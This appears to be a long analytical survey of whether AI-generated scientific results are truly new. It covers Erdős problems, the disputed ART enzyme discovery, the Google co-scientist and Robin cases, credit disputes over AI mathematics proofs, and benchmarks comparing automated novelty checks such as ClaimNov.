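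Volunteers seem to be good at finding earlier solutions. A forum user found Erdős's 1977 paper within hours, and van Doorn spotted the overlap with problem 367 within a week. KoishiChan, who searched the literature for problem 728, has a similar record. But this community exists only because the problems are famous as a collection, and an agent's theorem in a less popular area may never get the same attention.

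Press totals of problems AI has "solved" can consist largely of work by earlier mathematicians. In February 2026, Semafor's *AI solves tens of unsolved math problems* reported that AI tools had helped solve around 100 remaining Erdős problems, at first by finding existing solutions. By the end of June, the wiki listed 77 problems under literature search alone.

No later count appears to separate new solutions from rediscovered ones. In August 2026 Bloom's website listed 565 problems as solved and 652 as open, but these totals don't show which solutions came from AI or which repeated earlier ones. Jin, Ke and Sui (2026), in *The Gold Rush in AI4Math*, looked at all 32,944 mathematics papers posted to a large preprint server between 1 March and 20 August. In those that disclosed a substantive mathematical contribution by AI, they found 717 records of named open problems, 510 of which the papers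 described as fully resolved.

A language model assigned those labels from the papers' own descriptions, and nobody has checked each of the 510 claims against earlier literature. The Erdős tally's 30% rate of known results may not apply to these claims, because the tally covers many neglected problems from a single list, while the survey includes every area of mathematics and problems of very different prominence.

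### Results from 2026 that have stood as new

In January 2026 Tao wrote that most of the Erdős problems AI had solved without human help had short solutions using standard techniques. In many cases, people had found a very similar result in the literature after the AI produced its solution. Tao thought that, at the time, solutions that depended more on AI tended to be less difficult or novel.

On 20 May, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the unit distance conjecture. Erdős had asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart, and believed that the number grows only slightly faster than n. The model constructed sets of points with more such pairs than the conjecture allows, using ideas from algebraic number theory that nobody had successfully applied to the problem before. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*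 (2026), Bloom writes that it was one of Erdős's favourite problems. Bloom had put it on a list of the top ten a month earlier.

The case that this result is new is much stronger than it was for problem 397. Specialists had studied the unit distance problem for decades, and most believed the conjecture, so an earlier published counterexample would have attracted attention at once. Nine mathematicians commented on the proof in a companion paper. Within days, others used related techniques on further problems, which suggests that experts had not known about this approach.

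Other results from the year are convincing for similar reasons. Price and Barreto used a publicly available model to solve problem 1196, on sets of integers in which no number divides another, and wrote the resulting paper with Tao and others. Physics World, apparently describing the same result, says that mathematicians had worked on the problem for 60 years. They had all started from Erdős's framing in terms of probability, while the model used a different approach that took less than a page. In July the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions. This famous algebra conjecture gives a condition under which a polynomial map should have a polynomial inverse.

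The benchmark FrontierMath Erdős provides a more systematic test. Bloom chose 68 problems that were still open in August 2026, most of which had received a great deal of attention from mathematicians. An overlooked solution is therefore unlikely, and much less likely than for the 700 problems in the DeepMind study. In the standard test, GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, and each solution cost less than $250. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that the model solved five in total after further attempts, which brought the computing bill to more than $220,000. The model had no internet access and submitted its proofs in Lean, so the test checked their correctness.

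Checking for prior work is harder when a company releases many results at once. In October OpenAI published 719 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results, after giving an internal model about 4,000 problems. Jiang and colleagues report that the company soon withdrew three because they shared a sign error. Rereading a proof can reveal such an error, but finding an overlooked precedent requires a separate search for each result. The DeepMind team had found that search to be the hardest part of its work with only 13 solutions. In the disputes over credit for the Navier–Stokes and Yang–Mills results, the work at issue is not simply a published solution that a better search would have found.

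## Disputed discoveries and prior work that was not in print, 2025 to 2026

Scientists often know about a result for years before they publish it. It may be in a draft, a conference talk or a laboratory notebook, and colleagues may have heard about it, but a literature search won't find it.

Better search tools can't find earlier versions of an idea that exist only outside the published record. If u is the share of earlier versions that are unpublished, and r is the share of published versions that a check catches, then the check catches (1−u)r of all earlier versions. For example, if u is 0.2 and r is 0.9, the check catches 72%, and a perfect search would catch 80%.

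Nobody knows how large u is in any field. It is probably large in experimental biology, where a team may spend years testing an observation before writing it up. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, says his team was in this position when Anthropic announced in September 2026 that its model Claude had discovered the enzyme system they were studying.

### What the agents found

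On 23 September, Anthropic announced the first result from a biology laboratory it had set up that year. According to Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), Claude had "autonomously discovered a novel enzyme system" with only high-level direction from the company's scientists.

The system occurs in the DNA of bacteriophages, or phages, viruses that infect bacteria. It has three parts: a reverse transcriptase, which is an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA; a partner gene next to the enzyme's gene; and a long array of evenly spaced DNA repeats. Anthropic named the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases.

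The repeats attracted attention because they resemble CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that became the basis of modern gene editing. A CRISPR array stores RNA guides, which direct a protein to matching genetic material. The array in ART consists of units about 200 nucleotides (DNA letters) long. *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) reports that an array has 3 to 21 copies of the unit, and that no known example has the *cas* genes that accompany CRISPR.

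Anthropic's scientists showed in the laboratory that the array produces distinct short RNAs. In published data from a *Staphylococcus* phage, these made up up to 8% of the phage's RNA 15 minutes after infection. The scientists have not shown that the enzyme is active or uses these RNAs, and they don't know what the system does. The novelty claim therefore covers only which parts occur together.

### How the agents searched

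The scientists asked agents running Claude Mythos 5 to find new reverse transcriptase systems in a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters. One agent planned and carried out each task, and a second reviewed the work. In 21.5 hours and 949 sessions, the agents collected about 200,000 clusters of the enzyme, scored 3,564 families of possible partner genes and wrote 19 reports for people to read.

ART came from a detour in which, as Constantin describes it, an agent reading the raw DNA beside an unusual enzyme wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". Before reporting the pattern, the agent counted the repeats, compared them with systems already described, and looked for earlier papers.

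The agents therefore checked for prior work before any person reviewed the finding. But a literature search can support only the claim that nobody had published a description of ART. It provides little evidence about whether other biologists had already noticed the repeats.

After the search, the human authors directed the analysis while Claude wrote and ran the code, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026), a news article that quotes many of the statements in the dispute. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that Claude had "mostly, though not entirely" found the system. This is a weaker claim than "autonomously", the word used in the announcement, although the first phase did run without human intervention.

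### What was already in the literature

*An AI Went Looking Through DNA and Found Something Humans Had Missed* (Manney, 2026) quotes Anthropic acknowledging that previous studies had identified the enzyme, a reverse transcriptase. The company claimed that Claude "appears to be the first to notice the system's defining features", namely the array and the partner gene.

The technical report uses "novel" more loosely. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues describe ART as a "novel family of jumbo-phage RTs" (reverse transcriptases from phages with unusually large genomes) coupled with an array and a partner gene. The new part was the combination, but a reader could easily conclude that the enzymes themselves were new.

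The agents found the pattern in DNA that was already in a public database. A public sequence is not prior work in the usual sense, because somebody still has to notice the pattern and describe it. But anyone else who examined the same DNA could have noticed it too, which makes several independent discoveries more likely.

According to Bot Mutiny, Amodei also acknowledged that a Stanford team had earlier found a system "in some ways similar" to ART. That leaves less about ART that is surprising, though it doesn't refute the claim that ART is new.

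Some critics thought Anthropic had exaggerated the importance of the finding. *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ*, the Japanese version of an MIT Technology Review article, describes a widely shared post by a biologist who argued that finding a cluster of strange genes and repeats is often the easy part. The head of the drug company Eli Lilly agreed. Their argument is a fair objection to the comparison with CRISPR but not to the novelty claim, since an easy observation can still be new.

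### Mestre's objection

Four days after the announcement, the New York Times published an article by Carl Zimmer about Mestre's objection. The Irish Times reprinted it as *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), with a caption summarising the complaint that Mestre's team had been sharing its research with Claude and that Claude's finding matched the team's work.

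Mestre said he first came across the enzymes in jumbo phages in 2022. His team nicknamed them "jumbotrons" and studied them for four years without publishing the findings. He said of the array, which is central to Anthropic's claim, "we were aware of these repeats more than one year ago."

The team regularly used Anthropic's models to write code and draft manuscripts. Anadolu Ajansı's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog*, a Turkish summary of the interview, quotes Mestre as saying that the team had done so for three years and had given Claude important findings about the enzyme. He worried that this information had helped to train later models. His main question was whether Claude had reached its result by its own reasoning or partly through his team's work.

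Anthropic replied that it was "not aware of any previously published work describing the ART system". It also said that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts and that its molecular biology team had no access to them.

Mestre and Anthropic were partly answering different questions. The evidence is different for each of three questions: whether ART was published, whether anyone knew about it, and whether Claude drew on that knowledge.

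### Whether anyone had published it

Nobody appears to have found an earlier publication that describes the array and the partner gene together. Mestre himself says his team had not published. Anthropic's claim about the published record therefore stands unless somebody finds an overlooked paper or thesis.

The publicity makes it less likely that such a paper exists. Specialists had a reason to look for one after the announcement, and several were openly sceptical. If the array were well described in print, one of them would probably have said so by now.

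### Whether anyone knew about it

Other biologists probably knew about the system. Mestre's account is detailed, and Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes in San Francisco, told the Times, "Many of us know about these systems." Shipman's remark is less specific, since "these systems" could mean the enzymes in general or the enzymes together with their arrays. In its quoted statement, Anthropic did not dispute that Mestre's team had known about ART.

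The table separates the parts of the finding:

| Part of the finding | Published before September 2026 | Known to others without being published |
|---|---|---|
| The reverse transcriptase | Yes, as Anthropic acknowledges | Not applicable |
| The array of repeats beside it | No description known | Yes, according to Mestre |
| The partner gene | No description known | Unclear |
| The RNAs made from the array | Data from one phage, but no known description of the RNAs as part of ART | Unclear |
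| What the system does | No | Unclear |

Dated drafts or his team's saved conversations with Claude could confirm Mestre's account. If the account is right, Claude was not the first to notice the array, and that part of Anthropic's claim is false. The word "appears" made the claim more cautious, but a literature search could not have justified even the cautious version.

Asking specialists, who could be identified from the published literature, would have been a better way to test it. *UG/Abi*, by Mestre, Gao and colleagues, had described a diverse family of bacterial reverse transcriptases associated with defence, so Mestre was a known expert on such enzymes. Another co-author of that paper was Feng Zhang, the CRISPR pioneer whom Anthropic asked to review its report on ART. Zhang called the finding "genuinely intriguing", which is a comment on its interest rather than on who had seen it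 first.

A company that asks rival researchers whether its unpublished result is new may lose its lead, and a specialist with unpublished work of their own has reason to say nothing. Anthropic could have avoided these problems by claiming only to have written the first published description.

Anthropic has not changed the post's main wording. A version it modified on 28 October still has "novel enzyme system" in the headline and opening paragraph. "Novel" is defensible if it means that nobody had described the system in print, as scientists often use it to mean. "Discovered" is harder to defend if another team had known about the array for a year.

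### Whether Claude drew on Mestre's work

It is unsettled whether unpublished information from Mestre's team reached Anthropic's later models. The team gave Claude the information before Anthropic trained those models, so there was an opportunity. Mestre has not shown that this happened, and he presented it as a possibility worth raising.

Anthropic's denial covers the two most obvious routes, which are training on the conversations and staff reading them. The company is in the best position to know, but it has an interest in the answer, and outsiders can't check its training data. The denial would be easier to assess if Anthropic explained how it fits with the consumer terms it announced in August 2025, which allow training on chats from users who permit it. How much those terms matter here depends on the type of accounts Mestre's team used and their settings.

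The search records support Anthropic's position. Yoon and colleagues report that session transcripts show Claude identifying ART by examining the DNA directly and recognising the unusual repeats. They also examined the model's internal signals and attribute this behaviour to particular ones that respond to repeated DNA. Because the array was in the text Claude was reading, Claude did not need to have heard of ART to notice it.

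This evidence makes an independent discovery plausible but doesn't prove it. If a model had learned in training that certain phage enzymes have interesting arrays, it might look more closely at the DNA beside them, and its transcript would still show it finding the repeats in the sequence. The logs of Google's Aletheia similarly left it uncertain whether the system had reproduced earlier work without attribution.

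The match between the two findings is weak evidence of a leak. Both teams studied enzymes from the same kind of phage, and anyone who looks at the right stretch of DNA will find the same repeats. A shared mistake or arbitrary choice would be stronger evidence, because two independent teams would be unlikely to make the same one. Anthropic and Mestre gave the system different names, but this is only weak evidence against a leak, since a model could learn of a finding without learning its name.

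If Shipman is right that many biologists know about these systems, Claude was less likely to be the first to find this one. But it is also easier to believe that Claude could find it unaided, since several people apparently had.

Three further tests could help show whether prior knowledge led Mythos 5 to ART, though none would change the answer to whether Mestre knew first. Anthropic could let an independent auditor search the training data for "jumbotrons" and for the team's unpublished text. It could also repeat the original search with a model trained before Mestre's team shared its findings. Finally, it could place artificial arrays beside ordinary genes and see whether Mythos 5 picks them out equally often. If it did, there would be less reason to suspect that prior knowledge had led it to ART.

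### Google's co-scientist and a partly published answer

In an earlier case, an AI system reached a result that a laboratory had not yet published, but part of the answer was already in print. In February 2025 Google announced its AI co-scientist, an agent built on Gemini that proposes and ranks hypotheses. José Penadés's group at Imperial College London tested it by asking how the same kind of DNA element, which travels between bacteria in virus-like particles, could end up in very different bacterial species.

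Penadés's group had already found the answer in experiments. The elements make their own shells but use tails from phages, and the tail determines which bacteria a particle can enter. An element that picks up tails from different phages can therefore reach different species. The co-scientist ranked this hypothesis first. Penadés told the BBC that he emailed Google to ask whether it had access to his computer, and that the company said it did not.

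Google's system could have reached most of the answer without access to Penadés's computer. In 2023, Alqurainy and colleagues, including Penadés, had published *A widespread family of phage-inducible chromosomal islands only steals bacteriophage tails to spread in nature*. Michael Le Page reported in New Scientist that the system had received this paper as part of its input.

A step remained, but it was much smaller than the original question. In 2023 the group thought that an element could take tails only from phages infecting the same cell. It later found that the element's shells could also pick up tails outside the cell.

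The case is therefore good evidence that the system could usefully extend a published finding, but not that it worked out the whole mechanism, because the idea of stolen tails was in a paper it had been given.

### Robin and a claim about one drug

In *Robin* (2025), Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues made a narrower novelty claim. Their system, also called Robin, was built at the research organisation FutureHouse. It searched the literature for treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. It proposed helping a layer of cells behind the retina to clear debris, and suggested drugs to test. People ran the experiments and Robin analysed the results.

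The most promising candidate was ripasudil, a glaucoma drug that blocks the enzyme Rho kinase. In the laboratory, it helped the cells take up more debris. Ghareeb and colleagues wrote that nobody had previously proposed ripasudil for dry macular degeneration.

However, researchers had already linked the drug's target to the disease. In 2015, Zandi and colleagues reported in *ROCK-isoform-specific polarization of macrophages associated with age-related macular degeneration* that blocking one form of Rho kinase reduced abnormal blood vessel growth in mice. The paper doesn't refute the claim, because it used a drug other than ripasudil and such growth is typical of the wet form of the disease. But it shows how much the claim depends on naming one drug and one form of the disease. Robin's proposal can fairly be called "a new use for ripasudil", but calling it "a new treatment" would also require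 evidence that it works in patients.

### Credit disputes in mathematics

Two disputes in autumn 2026 were about credit for proofs whose correctness is not in question. On 8 September OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, showing that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies seeing that work, and says that Buckmaster's prompts to its coding tool in the preceding two months could not have influenced its model. As with ART, a literature search could not have found the unpublished work, and outsiders can't easily check what information the company or its model had. The second dispute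 is about acknowledgement in a proof concerning Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), Douglas, Gross and colleagues, a committee of outside experts, accepted OpenAI's proof but found that it did not properly credit the earlier human work it relies on. The theorem is still new, but less of the achievement belongs to the AI.

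## The 2026 test of novelty checks for wrong rejections and missed copies

A test that contains only copies, like Gupta and Pruthi's, cannot distinguish a good novelty check from one that rejects everything, because rejecting everything catches every copy.

In October 2026 Liu and colleagues tested seven existing novelty checks and their own, ClaimNov, for missed copies and wrong rejections. Most of the checks that caught nearly all the copies also rejected a large share of the new ideas. The exceptions were CoI-Agent's check and ClaimNov, which examines a proposal one contribution at a time.

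### Copies, new ideas and mixtures

Every check received a title, a description of 150 to 400 words, and a reference pool, which is a fixed list of earlier papers with their abstracts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made the final judgement in every check except one, a filter that only compares keywords.

For the copies, the researchers took papers that ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, had picked out as "spotlights" in 2026. The papers had first appeared after March 2026, and Sonnet's training data ended in January, so it could not know them from memory. After dropping five papers with unusable pools, the researchers had 95. Sonnet rewrote each one as a proposal at four levels of disguise:

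- The lightest disguise changed only the framing, from "we did" to "we propose".
- The next one paraphrased the whole text.
- A heavier one gave the work a different motivation, reordered its contributions and dropped the method's name.
- For the heaviest, the prompt asked for a text that "a hurried reader would take for an unrelated new idea", but that an expert comparing the two would recognise.

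This gave 380 copied proposals, each with a pool containing its source and up to 19 related papers. The researchers then ran the same proposals again with the source removed from the pool. A check should pass them this time, because nothing in the pool contains the idea. If it still rejects a proposal, the earlier rejection did not depend on the source.

To get the new ideas, the researchers had Sonnet write 100 ideas based on each of 30 papers from NeurIPS 2025, another major conference. Claude Opus 4.6 then compared each idea's contributions with the eight most similar papers from before the cutoff and the eight most similar from after it. The researchers kept an idea if at least one contribution appeared in the later papers and none appeared in the earlier ones. Of the 3,000 ideas, 407 qualified, and the test used 400. The label "later published" is therefore loose, because an idea could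 qualify even if other researchers had published only one of its contributions.

Two more sets contained proposals that were only partly new. One had 160 proposals that Sonnet rewrote from conference submissions. A reviewer of each submission had said that one of its contributions already existed in a particular earlier paper. The other set had 100 hybrids, each made by inserting an earlier paper's main contribution into an idea published later. An ideal check would pass a hybrid and name the paper that the old part came from.

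### The trade-off between the two errors

| Check | Copies rejected (of 380) | Same proposals rejected without the source (of 380) | Later-published ideas rejected | Hybrids passed (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues | 380 | 359 | 96% | 0 |
| AI Scientist, version 1 | 380 | 91 | 52% | 18 |
| AI Scientist, version 2 | 362 | 117 | 39% | 29 |
| CoI-Agent | 368 | 31 | 3.8% | 76 |
| ARC (keywords only) | 85 | 0 | 0% | 100 |
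| ClaimNov | 367 | 18 | 1.5% | 91 |

Si and colleagues' check caught every copy but also rejected 94% of the same proposals when their source was missing. Its perfect catch rate is therefore almost no evidence that it can recognise a copy.

A simple score for each check is the share of copies it caught minus the share of later-published ideas it rejected. A coin toss scores 0 and a perfect check scores 1. Si and colleagues' check scores 0.04, the AI Scientist's first version 0.48, CoI-Agent 0.93 and ClaimNov 0.95. ResearchAgent, another agent in the test, scores −0.10 because it rejected 98.5% of the later-published ideas but 89% of the copies.

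ARC made the opposite mistake. It never rejected a new idea, but it caught only the most lightly disguised copies, which still shared many words with the source.

Some of these results depend on rules that Liu and colleagues added, because ResearchAgent, ScholarEval and the second version of the AI Scientist give no pass-or-fail verdict of their own. ScholarEval rejected nothing under the rule added for it. With the most favourable threshold, it caught 359 copies and rejected 29.5% of the later-published ideas.

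### From rejecting 1% to rejecting 96%

In 2024, the novelty and feasibility filters in Si and colleagues' agent together removed about 1% of its proposals. In 2026, the same novelty check rejected nearly everything it was given, but several things had changed since 2024.

The 2026 test used a much newer model as the judge than the original did, Claude Sonnet 4.6 instead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The judge read a short description of each idea, while the original agent wrote proposals of one to two pages, with more detail to distinguish an idea from similar work. The original also searched Semantic Scholar by keyword, which could return loosely related papers. In the 2026 test, the comparison papers for each new idea came from the references and early follow-ups of the paper that inspired the idea, so the judge always had closely related work to compare it with.

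The number of comparisons can't explain the difference in rejection rates. The 2024 check compared a proposal with ten papers and rejected it after a single match, while the 2026 version compared it with five. If the comparisons were independent, a 1% rejection rate over ten papers would mean a match in about one in 1,000 comparisons, and a 96% rate over five papers would mean a match in nearly half.

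The newer model and the crowded pools do not fully explain why Si and colleagues' check rejected more ideas, because CoI-Agent's check used the same model, ideas and pools but rejected only 3.8%. The main difference was how closely a paper had to match the idea. Si and colleagues' check looks for a paper with the same problem and approach, which a strict reader can find in many neighbouring papers, while CoI-Agent's prompt requires a match close to plagiarism.

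Other evidence suggests that wording matters this much. In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026) gave AI judges pairs of ideas, one from a highly rated conference paper and one generated by an older model. One prompt said that conference reviewers had found one idea novel and the other not. Removing that statement changed GPT-5.4's verdict on 55.8% of the pairs. For each of those pairs, at least one of the two verdicts must be wrong, whichever idea was more novel.

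Sternlicht and colleagues also looked at ten cases in which seeing related papers turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. In one, the judge had called a combination of two concepts novel, but when given separate papers on each concept, it dismissed the idea as "a direct combination of existing ingredients". A judge given many closely related papers has many chances to make this mistake.

Nobody has rerun the 2024 agent while changing one thing at a time, so we don't know how much each change contributed. Most plausibly, a loosely worded question did little harm until the search returned closer papers and a newer model answered it, and then it did a great deal.

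### Checking one proposal claim by claim

ClaimNov works in five steps. GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap model, first extracts the proposal's contributions, usually two or three, and labels each as a problem, a method, a resource or a result. The system then finds the most similar contributions of the same kind in the pool, at least ten if there are enough, with no more than one from each paper. GPT-4o-mini rates how fully each one covers the new claim, from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (complete), and a formula combines the ratings. Finally, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reads the claims, their matches and the abstracts, and decides whether any single paper already has the same core problem and approach.

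Liu and colleagues trace one of the heaviest disguises through these steps. Its source is a paper on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. The program's "policy" determines which actions it takes, and learning can become unstable if the policy changes too much in one update. The paper discourages large changes with a soft constraint instead of cutting them off at a fixed limit. ClaimNov extracted four claims from the disguised version:

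| Claim | Kind | Best coverage | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stabilise learning by controlling how the policy's behaviour is distributed | Method | 4, by the source | 0.39 |
| Put a soft limit on how widely the new policy departs from the old one | Method | 4, by the source | 0.39 |
| Learn better from less data than PPO, a standard algorithm | Result | 4, by the source | 0.38 |
| Evaluate the approach on language-model reasoning and robot control | Problem | 2, by another paper | 0.75 |

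To get the novelty figures, ClaimNov converts the ratings 1 to 5 into coverage values e of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. It sorts them from highest to lowest and takes a weighted average in which each match counts half as much as the one before:

coverage = (e₁ + e₂/2 + e₃/4 + …) / (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …)

The best three matches for the first claim had ratings of 4, 3 and 3, so they add 0.75 + 0.25 + 0.125 = 1.125 to the numerator. The weaker matches raise this to about 1.22. Dividing that by the total weight, almost 2, gives a coverage of 0.61 and a novelty of 0.39.

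The proposal's overall score is another weighted average. Problems count 0.4, results 0.3, methods 0.2 and resources 0.1, which gives

(0.2 × 0.39 + 0.2 × 0.39 + 0.3 × 0.38 + 0.4 × 0.75) / 1.1 = 0.52

A complete copy therefore scores as about half new, largely because the plan for evaluating the method counts as a "problem" and carries the most weight. The researchers found no cut-off for this score that worked well, so the last step uses a judge. In this case, the judge found that one paper covered three of the four claims, rejected the proposal and named the source. With the source removed, the judge accepted the same text.

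### Why separate claims reduce wrong rejections

A judge that must give one verdict on a whole proposal can reject it because of a single match with prior work. Listing the claims separately can help the same judge identify that only one of them is old. Liu and colleagues tested this by replacing the list of claims with the eight most similar abstracts, while keeping the judge and its instructions the same. Wrong rejections of ideas that were later published rose from 1.5% to 11.8%, while the number of copies caught hardly changed.

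Splitting up the proposal helps only if the final decision still considers the whole proposal. Another variant of ClaimNov rejected any proposal whose central claim had been established by an earlier paper. It caught all 380 copies but also rejected 57% of the later-published ideas.

ClaimNov's advantage is clearest for work that is partly new. Of the 160 proposals with a disputed contribution, 62 came from papers the conference had accepted. ClaimNov rejected 3% of those 62, compared with 10% for CoI-Agent, 53% for the AI Scientist's first version and 81% for Si and colleagues' check. One of the accepted papers treated designing a molecule and planning its synthesis as a single task. A reviewer had attributed part of its method to an earlier paper. ClaimNov rated the earlier paper as only partly covering the proposal and passed the proposal.

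ClaimNov was much worse at identifying where the disputed contribution came from. Its top-ranked paper matched the one the reviewer had named in only 21% of cases, compared with 37% for simply choosing the paper whose text was closest in meaning to the whole proposal. Liu and colleagues explain that reviewers often name a paper that resembles the submission as a whole, while ClaimNov ranks papers by how well they cover one claim.

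ClaimNov also can't find a match for a claim it never extracted. It extracted a claim of the right kind for all 42 disputed methods, but for only 12 of the 39 disputed resources, such as datasets. The low figure is partly due to the test, because annotators who examined 100 of the disputes judged only 59 to be genuine challenges to novelty.

### Weaker results on ideas that nobody disguised

The 97% catch rate was measured on copies that a model made on purpose. ClaimNov did far worse on generated ideas that happened to match earlier work. Opus had matched 837 of the 3,000 ideas to an earlier paper, and the researchers report ClaimNov's verdicts on 407 of them. ClaimNov rejected 72 of the 407, or 18%. The same judge rejected 55% when it read abstracts instead of claims.

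Some of those matches were wrong. Annotators checked 15 and agreed that nine of the ideas already existed. If that proportion held for all 407, and every idea ClaimNov rejected was a true match, its catch rate would still be only about 30%.

The annotators also read 45 of the supposedly new, later-published ideas alongside the 20 most similar earlier papers. They confirmed 28 as new and judged that the other 17 had already been done. ClaimNov rejected none of the 17, and CoI-Agent rejected two. ClaimNov's low false alarm rate therefore seems to come partly from rarely rejecting generated ideas. But only one annotator judged each idea, and experts often disagree about whether an idea is new.

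The audit also means that some of the rejections counted as wrong in the main test were right. Even so, Si and colleagues' check rejected 24 of the 28 ideas that the annotators confirmed as new. The AI Scientist's first version rejected 11 of the 28, or 39%, somewhat lower than the 52% in the main test.

The test did not measure open search either. A real literature search covers millions of papers, but in the test the source of every copy was already in a pool of about 20. ClaimNov caught 35 of the 40 most heavily disguised copies in those pools, and 28 when the researchers enlarged the pools to about 200 papers. CoI-Agent caught 35 of the same 40 in the larger pools, but it also rejected eight of them with the source removed, compared with one for ClaimNov.

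Sonnet both wrote and judged the disguises and the new ideas, which may have made them unusually easy or hard for it to assess. The researchers therefore repeated the judging with two models from other companies. The list of claims again reduced wrong rejections, from 25 to 1 of the 400 later-published ideas for one model and from 104 to 26 for the other. Sonnet judging its own text therefore does not fully explain why the list helps, though Sonnet had still written every proposal.

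Liu and colleagues were also evaluating their own method, and they had used some of the test items to develop it. Leaving those items out barely changed its results. Its lead over CoI-Agent is less certain, because 14 of CoI-Agent's 15 wrong rejections involved ideas based on the same conference paper. After the researchers adjusted for such clusters, the two checks showed no statistically significant difference on copies and new ideas. All the proposals concerned AI research, and the weights for problems, methods, resources and results reflect that field's practices, so the figures may not apply to biology or mathematics.

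### What a 97% judge leaves behind

Suppose again that an agent produces 1,000 ideas, 200 of them with prior work, and that its search finds the source for half of those 200. A judge that recognises 97% of copies when given their sources will reject 97 and let the other 103 through. If it also wrongly rejects 1.5% of the 800 new ideas, 788 of them pass. The agent then presents 891 ideas as new, but nearly 12% of them have prior work.

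With a search that found 90% of the sources, the same judge would leave about 25 copies, or 3% of the ideas that passed. If the judge instead recognised only 30% of the copies whose sources the search found, as it might with undisguised ideas, 170 copies would remain, or about 18% of the ideas that passed.

A stricter judge does not make up for missing sources. The next table applies four checks from the test to the same 1,000 ideas, assuming that each check has the same rejection rate as in the test for copies whose source is missing. This is why ClaimNov's figure is slightly below 12%.

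| Check | Ideas passed | Copies among them | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 200 | 20% |
| ClaimNov | 887 | 99 | 11% |
| CoI-Agent | 865 | 95 | 11% |
| AI Scientist, version 1 | 462 | 76 | 16% |
| Si and colleagues | 38 | 6 | 15% |

Si and colleagues' check would discard 768 of the 800 new ideas, and the few ideas left would still include copies. The exact shares of copies left by the two strict checks are uncertain, because the rejection rates for copies and for new ideas come from different test sets. But when the source is missing, a judge has little basis for telling a copy from a new idea. If it rejects both at the same rate, copies will still make up 100 in 900, or 11%, of the ideas it accepts, however strict it is.

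### How many systems search at all

Liu and colleagues also surveyed how other research systems assess novelty. They report 17 systems, but their table lists 16. Ten of these search for earlier work when they assess an idea, although two search only a fixed collection. Five rely on the model's memory or on papers gathered at an earlier stage. The remaining one, SCI-IDEA, converts numerical scores into a yes-or-no flag, and its developers have not released the code.

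The five systems that don't search can't reject a particular idea for lack of novelty. They score it, rank it against others, pick one from a batch or review the finished paper. VirSci does search, but it also ends with a vote between ideas, so six of the 16 systems can only score or compare. If every idea in a batch is a copy, such a system will still put one of them first.

A system may search for prior work without acting on what it finds. The AI Scientist's second version puts the search results into a related-work section, and a person chooses which idea to pursue. Users can ignore the advice from ARC's keyword filter.

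### What novelty scores measure

Researchers often validate a novelty score by comparing it with human reviewers' scores. In *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics*, Liu and Zhai (2026) found a case where this comparison was badly misleading. RAG-Novelty, which has a model rate papers from 1 to 10 with the help of search results, had a correlation of 0.69 with reviewers' scores for technical novelty. But when Liu and Zhai added an exact copy of a paper to the collection RAG-Novelty searched, the paper's score fell in only 28% of cases.

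RAG-Novelty's scores apparently reflected a paper's quality rather than its novelty. They agreed with reviewers' scores just as well when the researchers gave it search results for an unrelated paper, and the agreement disappeared when they considered only accepted papers. Reviewers tend to give good papers high marks for novelty too, so a model can match their scores by rating how good an abstract looks.

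The AI Scientist's check did better in the same study. Its estimate that a paper was novel fell for 70% of exact copies and 73% of paraphrases, compared with 50% expected by chance. These rates are far below the 380 out of 380 it achieved in October, but the figures are not directly comparable because the earlier test used GPT-4o-mini as the judge, used much larger collections of papers, and measured a change in the estimate rather than a verdict. Liu and Zhai also tested OpenNovelty, which compares a paper's contributions with earlier work one at a time. It identified every exact copy and at least 96% of paraphrases, with no false matches among 99 unaltered cases.

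A convincing explanation is not good evidence of a correct verdict either. *Is this Idea Novel?* (Schopf and Färber, 2026) tested language models on 1,381 ideas from conference papers that reviewers had rated for novelty. The models gave reasons much like the reviewers' but often gave substantially different scores. The reviewers' scores have the same weakness Liu and Zhai identified, so some of the disagreement may be about quality more than novelty.

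Judges may also favour ideas from other models. Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, compared research questions written by GPT-5.5 with questions reconstructed from published papers. Two experts and two AI judges assessed 50 pairs for which question was less obvious:

| Judge | Preferred GPT-5.5's question | Preferred the paper's question |
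|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52% | 18% |
| Expert 1 | 14% | 78% |
| Expert 2 | 38% | 56% |

The experts said many of GPT-5.5's questions were narrow and too close to the background papers. But they agreed with each other on only 60% of the pairs, and a question can be obvious even if nobody has asked it before. The study is therefore better evidence about the judges' taste than about missed copies.

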